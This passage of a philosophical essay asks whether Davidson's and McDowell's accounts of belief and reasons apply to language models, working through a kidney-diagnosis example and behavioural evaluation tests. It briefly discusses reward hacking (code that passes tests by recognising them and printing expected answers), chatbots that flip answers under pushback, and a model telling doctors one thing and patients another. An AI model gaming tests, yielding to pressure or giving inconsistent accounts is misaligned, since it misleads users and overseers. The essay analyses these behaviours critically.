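But the interpreter and the model now have the scan in common, and she may wonder whether its verdict is about the scan or about the kidney. Following Davidson, she could look for a point where several causal chains meet. Suppose the model also sees blood results and a description of how the man felt a month later. If it treats all of them as evidence on one question, and rejects the scan when the other evidence shows that the machine was faulty, its verdict is hard to explain as a belief about the scan.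 The scan, the blood results and the symptoms all depend on the state of the man's kidneys. The model might still be predicting what a doctor would conclude from these records, so the interpreter would also need cases where the doctor was wrong.

Tools let the model change things as well as respond to them. A model that is writing software may report that a file is missing, create it and run the program again. The interpreter can open the same folder, delete the file and see what the model does next. Words such as "file" and "error" therefore have the kind of connection with a shared environment that Davidson asked for, and an interpreter can be more confident about a model's beliefs about its code than about its beliefs about a stranger's kidneys. (Whether an error message gives the model a reason to change its mind, in the sense that mattered to McDowell, is a separate question.)

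Developers can also train a model on the results of its actions, for example by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. On Mollo and Millière's theory, this should help because the reward no longer depends on a rater's opinion, though it still depends on a particular check. If a program can pass the tests by recognising them and printing the expected answers, training may favour states that track what the tests accept, even if they don't track whether the program works. The same problem arises in the hospital example, where the check is the doctors' notes. Biopsies are a better check because it is harder to match their results without getting the disease right, and training on several independent checks should work better still.

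Training on results might also produce states that track something English has no word for. A state could survive training because it helps the model write programs that run, or predict which patients will become ill, even if no human classifies programs or patients that way. Davidson would have denied that a state nobody could interpret was a thought. Cappelen and Dever are open to minds whose contents differ from ours, and ask whether language models could express contents that humans can't grasp. If such a model wrote that a man had kidney disease, the sentence could have its ordinary English meaning but be only the closest English approximation to what the model believed.

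## Does McDowell's objection apply to behavioural evaluation?

McDowell objected that, on Davidson's account, the world causes people's beliefs but gives them no reasons for those beliefs. An evaluator who works out a language model's beliefs from its answers and bets seems open to the same objection, particularly if the model has only received text.

Web searches found no scholarly paper that applies McDowell's objection to language models. An unsigned essay, *When AI Sounds Right* (2026), uses his image of frictionless spinning to describe a pattern many users have noticed. A user asks a chatbot to check its answer, and the chatbot changes it. The user pushes back, and the chatbot changes the answer again, sometimes back to the original. Nobody has added any information, so nothing in the conversation shows which version was right. The essay includes no measurements, and it concerns whether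 to trust an answer, not what the answer is about.

Philosophers who discuss whether models can have reasons often start from Robert Brandom's theory, which explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inference. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore this theory as a framework for understanding language models. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs in Sellars's space of reasons if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* denies that sophisticated behaviour is enough, because taking part also requires a normative standing that current models lack.

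McDowell would require more than Marchettoni does, because he disagrees with Brandom about experience. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), McDowell attacks Brandom's idea that experience contributes to knowledge of the world only as a cause. A model could defend its verdict on a patient, however many questions it was asked, without having experienced anything. To apply McDowell's objection to models, we have to reason from what he wrote about Davidson.

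### Do models build a closed world of their own?

The nearest published debate is about whether a language model's words refer to our world or only to one that the model has built. *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (Fazi 2025) defends the second view against *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (Denson 2025). Fazi had proposed in 2024 that a model combines its representations into a unified whole, somewhat as Kant thought a mind does. She held that because the model has no senses, its words don't refer to anything outside it, and that it has "a world" of its own, with its own internal order.

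Denson replied with an argument of Davidson's. To show that a speaker's concepts belonged to a separate world, we would have to find that we couldn't translate the speaker's language. But if we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it was a language. Models are very good at translation, and their users understand most of what they write. When a model invents a reference, people can recognise the mistake only because they take most of its other words to be about familiar things. Denson concluded that a model's sentences are broadly about the world we live in. The model's contact with that world depends on the people who wrote its training text, who serve as its "exteriorized senses".

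Fazi answers that the mistake exists only for the people who notice it. The model has produced a probable continuation, as it always does, and for the model an output is true if it coheres with the rest of its representations. She compares models to aliens who land on Earth. They might build a shared space with humans to cooperate in, but they would still come from their own world. So she counts three worlds: ours, the machine's and the shared one.

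Denson is right that nobody could mark a model's answers without taking them to be about our world. But Fazi can accept this, because it concerns what the marker has to assume. A different problem for her position is that if coherence made the model's representations true, a model that consistently placed Paris in Belgium would be right about its own world, and a map could not prove it wrong. It would then be hard to say what its representations were about, since any other consistent set would be just as true.

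Neither Denson nor Fazi defends the claim that models have beliefs. Denson thinks people interpret a model's sentences without supposing that it believes them, and Fazi reserves judgement on whether AI can make meaning. McDowell would presumably agree with Denson that there is only one world. But he would have some sympathy with Fazi's reply, because an error that only an onlooker can see gives the model no reason to change its mind.

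### The argument against the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator tests a model only for consistency. She compares its probabilities, bets and recommendations with one another, and never finds out which patients were ill. McDowell's worry about coherence suggests this argument:

1. A consistency test scores a model's outputs only by how well they fit one another.
2. If an interpreter changes what the outputs are about in a systematic way, they fit one another exactly as well as before.
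3. So every score stays the same.
4. If a score would be the same whichever of two contents the outputs had, it is no evidence for one content over the other.
5. So a consistency test can't show what a model's beliefs are about.

The model gives the seventy-year-old man a 30% chance of kidney disease, recommends screening him at a threshold of 20%, accepts a bet on the disease at four to one and declines one at two to one. An interpreter could take everything in each prompt and reply to be about the next patient in the file, and everything about the last patient to be about the first. The 30% would then be about, say, a forty-year-old woman, but so would the screening recommendation and the bets. The answers would still agree, because they would all still be about the same patient, and Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number would predict the model's decisions just as well. The consistency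 score therefore doesn't even show which patient the model has a belief about.

Nobody would take this interpretation seriously, because the man's record came from the man. But an evaluator who rejects it for that reason is relying on how the record is connected with the world, as well as on how the answers fit together.

Consistency can still be weak evidence of contact with the world. *Are language models rational?* points out that people learn from a world without contradictions, whereas models learn from text that contains many. If a model trained on contradictory text gives consistent answers, something must have led it to favour some of that text over the rest. This might be the facts, since accurate writers tend to agree, or just the most common opinion. The evaluator can't tell which from the consistency score.

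This argument doesn't depend on McDowell's view of experience. Its second premise relies on the same kind of systematic swap as the permutation argument about Paris and Rome, and someone who thinks experience never justifies anything could accept it.

### The argument against the model

Suppose the evaluator now gets the results of biopsies. Of every 100 patients to whom the model gave a 30% chance, about 30 turn out to have kidney disease. She has compared the outputs with the facts, and they match. McDowell's objection to Davidson suggests that this still isn't enough:

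1. A system has beliefs about the world only if the world can give it reasons for some of them.
2. A fact gives a system a reason only if the fact is available to the system, and not just to someone watching.
3. The biopsy results are available to the evaluator but not to the model.
4. The training that brought the model's outputs into line with such facts caused its states without giving it reasons for them.
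5. So the match between outputs and facts doesn't show that the model has beliefs about the world.

The biopsies give the evaluator a good reason to trust the figure of 30%, but the model has no access to them. If she asks for its reasons, it can write, as a doctor might, that the man is seventy and that kidney disease becomes more common with age. McDowell would ask what supports this reason, as he did with Holmes. The doctor has met many old people and could examine this one, whereas the model has a record containing the characters "70" and whatever it learned from other text.

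*Language Without Propositions* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the premise about training. Researchers adjusted a model so that it named Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, and the model then became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Learning about Windhoek gives nobody a reason to doubt that Moscow is the capital of Russia, so the adjustment worked more like a blow on the head than like evidence. Training on text can look more like learning, however. The model trained on thousands of invented documents about baking at 450°F later used the claim in related tasks, as a reader who believed the documents would. The premise is therefore less secure for ordinary training than for direct corrections like the Windhoek one.

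The brain-in-a-vat example supports McDowell's objection less here than it did against Davidson. McDowell complained that an interpreter could exchange the objects of the brain's beliefs while everything seemed the same to the brain. Byrne calls the result a "thick veil of ideas" between the believer and the objects. An evaluator can likewise switch the objects of a model's beliefs between patients and records without changing anything for the model. But if nothing seems any way to a text-only model, it has no ideas to form a veil. McDowell would then have to rely directly on the premise that a believer needs reasons from the world. Since he thinks experience has to provide those reasons, he is committed to a version of the old view that thinking requires sensing. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) finds support for that view in Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume.

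### Can evaluators reply by checking the facts?

Evaluators rarely rely on consistency alone. They also score answers against the world, which is a good reply to the argument against the evaluator. Suppose biopsies show that 100 of 1,000 patients have kidney disease, and the model names 150 patients as ill, including 75 of those 100. If its verdicts are about the patients whose records it read, 900 of the 1,000 are right. If each verdict is about the next patient in a randomly ordered file, only about 780 are right, and the model has found about 15 of the 100 ill patients instead of 75. The two interpretations give the same consistency score, but checking the verdicts against the biopsies easily distinguishes them.

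In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose software settings and explain their choices. In a field where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their choices worked more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In a field where they could observe more, their explanations were correct more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both fields, so a test of coherence would have missed both gaps. The study covered only two fields, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between the gaps ran from 33 to 91 points.

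As usual, this reply requires the evaluator to read the answers as ordinary English and to have cases in which a patient's biopsy contradicts the doctor's notes.

The reply doesn't help against the argument about the model's reasons, which already allows that the outputs match the facts. Chacón Sartori calls an explanation *grounded* if the causes it names match what researchers observe, and the researchers, not the system, make this comparison. Chacón Sartori also requires a *basing relation*, meaning that a system acts as it does because of the explanation it gives. This comes closer to what McDowell wants, since it concerns the system's own reasons. However, it connects a system's explanations with its actions, whereas McDowell asks how the world gives a believer reasons for its beliefs.

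### Can causes and history take the place of reasons?

A follower of Davidson can reject the premise that a believer needs reasons from the world. On this view, what a belief is about depends on its causes and on how the believer learned, whether or not the causes are also reasons. Lucy's belief was about Peano because of where the name on the website came from, even though the website gave her a poor reason for the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic (selection-based) theories of representation, none of which requires the world to give a system reasons. Denson's suggestion that human writers serve as the model's senses also fits this reply, since the writers causally connect kidneys to the model.

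Byrne further supports the reply by observing that coherentism and the Myth of the Given are both theories of what justifies beliefs, not of what gives them content. If claims the model rates as 30% likely turn out true about 30% of the time, the model has at least what Byrne calls "schmeasons", and McDowell would have to show that these aren't enough for content.

One problem with the reply is that it makes content very easy to have. A state in a frog's brain can represent flies, although the frog presumably has no reasons for anything and may have no beliefs. Someone who uses this reply to defend the model still has to explain why its states are beliefs and not just representations.

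The other drawback matters more to an evaluator, because a system's history isn't part of its behaviour. As with Swampman, a trained network and a duplicate formed by chance might have different beliefs even though they answer every prompt the same way. So this reply lets the model have beliefs, but it implies that behaviour alone doesn't determine them. In practice evaluators can accept this, since developers know how they trained their models.

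### Is prediction all that anyone claims?

An interpretationist can reply that McDowell is asking for something evaluators never claimed to provide, since calling the model 30% confident only summarises and predicts its answers and choices. Chacón Sartori, following Dennett, similarly applies words like "grounded" to models according to what their outputs do, regardless of their inner experience.

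*Dispositionalism* offers another version of this reply. *AI Wellbeing* explains that, for dispositionalists, believing something consists in having suitable dispositions. A *narrow* dispositionalist counts dispositions to behave in certain ways and to form other mental states. A *wide* dispositionalist also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that the man was healthy. Appropriate answers and bets could be good evidence that a model meets the narrow standard, but they wouldn't settle whether it meets the wide one. The wide standard also differs from McDowell's, because he wants experiences to give a believer reasons, and a feeling of surprise may come only after the belief.

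Interpretationists already attribute some reasons to the model. They say it recommends a test because it is 30% confident and wants to avoid missing the disease. McDowell would ask what reason it has for being 30% confident. Interpretationists can extend their prediction to cover that reason too. The model's confidence should rise if the evaluator adds diabetes to the man's record and stay the same if she changes only his name.

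A drawback of this reply is that when two contents predict the same outputs, the interpretationist has to say that neither is more correct, even if one is about kidneys and the other about doctors' notes. The reply also weakens accusations of dishonesty. If an evaluator called the model's letter to the man a lie, she would mean that she can best predict the model by supposing it knew better. A doctor accused of lying to a patient would assume the accusation was about what was in her mind. An interpretationist can say that facts about the doctor's mind are also facts about how best to predict her, but many people will find that hard to accept.

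### Is a tool result a reason?

Suppose the model orders a blood test for the man. The laboratory's software reports in a line of text that his kidneys are filtering at less than half the normal rate. The model raises its estimate of the chance that he has kidney disease from 30% to 80% and cites the result. It seems natural to say that the world has given the model a reason and the model has responded to it.

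The believer in this case would have to be the whole agent. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the bare network from a conversational agent, in which one loop repeatedly picks words from the network's output and another alternates between the agent's turns and the user's. He thinks that applying the word "belief" to the agent is a little closer to its ordinary use. After the blood test, the agent's transcript has changed but the network's weights have not.

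An evaluator can test whether the agent is responding to a reason or just reacting to new text:

- She writes "Are you sure?" and adds no information. The model's estimate should stay near 30%. A model that changes its mind each time, as in *When AI Sounds Right*, fails here.
- She reports a positive result from a test that detects 80% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. By Bayes' theorem, the estimate should rise to about 63%.
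- She says that the laboratory had swapped the man's sample with another patient's. The estimate for the man should fall back to about 30%, and the estimate for the other patient should rise.

A system that only reacted to the word "positive" would probably fail the last test. If a model passed all three tests across many patients and wordings, it would be treating the result as evidence about the person whose blood was tested, which is about as much as we would ask of a doctor who worked from laboratory reports.

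McDowell would still ask whether the tool result does for the model what seeing the marks on the skin does for Holmes. Like an experience, the result comes from outside the model's thinking, so the model can't decide its content, and it bears on the verdict. It is also already in words, so nobody could object that it lacks concepts. But it describes the man's kidneys rather than showing them, and the description can give the model a reason only if the model understands the word "kidney". Unlike the Given, which was supposed to come directly from the world but had no content, the tool result has content, but only because people gave its words a meaning. If we don't yet know how any of the model's sentences could be about kidneys, adding the tool result doesn't explain it.

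A doctor who never meets the man relies on the same line of text, and McDowell needn't deny that it gives her a reason, since he thinks a German speaker can simply hear "Es schneit" as a remark about snow. But the doctor can use the report because she learned what kidneys are partly by seeing and touching things. If a system already had some contact with the world, a tool result could extend it, but it is harder to see how tool results could provide that contact in the first place.

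Checking the result doesn't remove the difficulty. *Language Without Propositions* notes that text from an internet search is no more guaranteed to be true than the rest of a prompt, and the same applies to a laboratory's report. The model could sensibly order a second test from another laboratory and become more confident if the results agreed, though it would still be comparing one report with another. Davidson could accept that, but McDowell wanted the reason to come from something other than a further belief or report.

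McDowell's standard is easier to meet when a belief is about text. If the model opens a file and reads that line 12 sets the screening threshold at 20%, the prompt then contains the line itself rather than somebody's description of it. If anything plays the role of experience for a text-only model, it is the prompt, and the prompt presents text. So the standard might allow the model to have beliefs about the man's record but not about his kidneys. This would be a problem for an evaluator who hoped to show that the model's verdict was about more than records.

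Images are a better candidate for experience. Suppose the model receives a scan and raises its estimate because one kidney looks shrunken. On McDowell's original view, the scan could justify that judgement only if the model's experience already had the content that the kidney was shrunken. *McDowell's New Conceptualism* notes that he later dropped this requirement. It might then be enough for the scan to present the kidney's outline and for the model to recognise what the outline meant, as a birdwatcher recognises a cardinal.

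The evaluator could ask the model which part of the scan changed its estimate, cover that part and show the scan again in a new conversation. If the estimate fell back to 30%, and covering other parts made little difference, the reason the model gave would be one that had affected its verdict. This would be evidence of the basing relation that Chacón Sartori requires, though it wouldn't show that the model had experienced anything.

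McDowell would have to say what was missing. He might accept that a system has a reason if it responds to the outline, can say so and withdraws its verdict when the outline turns out to be misleading. Some models could then have reasons, and behaviour could help to show that they do. Or he might require conscious experience. These tests couldn't then settle the matter, but he would have to argue that a belief can't be about kidneys without conscious experience. Anyone who uses this reply is assuming that the less demanding view of reasons is right, and must also concede the simplest case, in which a model reads the man's record, writes "30%" and receives nothing more.

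### What could evaluators still do if McDowell were right?

McDowell's objection mostly leaves intact the evidence that behavioural evaluation provides. Agreement among a model's outputs can't show what they are about, but evaluators can also use biopsies, mistaken notes and swapped samples. The argument against the model doesn't make these methods less informative about what its answers track. If the argument succeeded, it would show that a model's answers could track kidney disease without the model having any belief about it.

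On the constitutive question, the objection depends on the premise that the world must give a believer reasons. Someone who accepts this premise should deny that matching the facts is enough to give a model beliefs about kidneys, and should take models that receive images more seriously than text-only models. McDowell hasn't given others a strong enough reason to accept it, but those who reject it by appealing to history have to agree with him that matching the facts isn't enough.

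Even if McDowell were right, a hospital could still use the model's estimates as long as about 30 in every 100 patients given a 30% chance of being ill turned out to be ill. Developers could predict which tests the model would order, discover that it told doctors one thing and patients another, and check whether further training had removed the difference. MASK would still measure how often pressure makes a model contradict the answers it gives to neutral questions. But researchers couldn't call those contradictions lies, because lying about something requires having beliefs about it.
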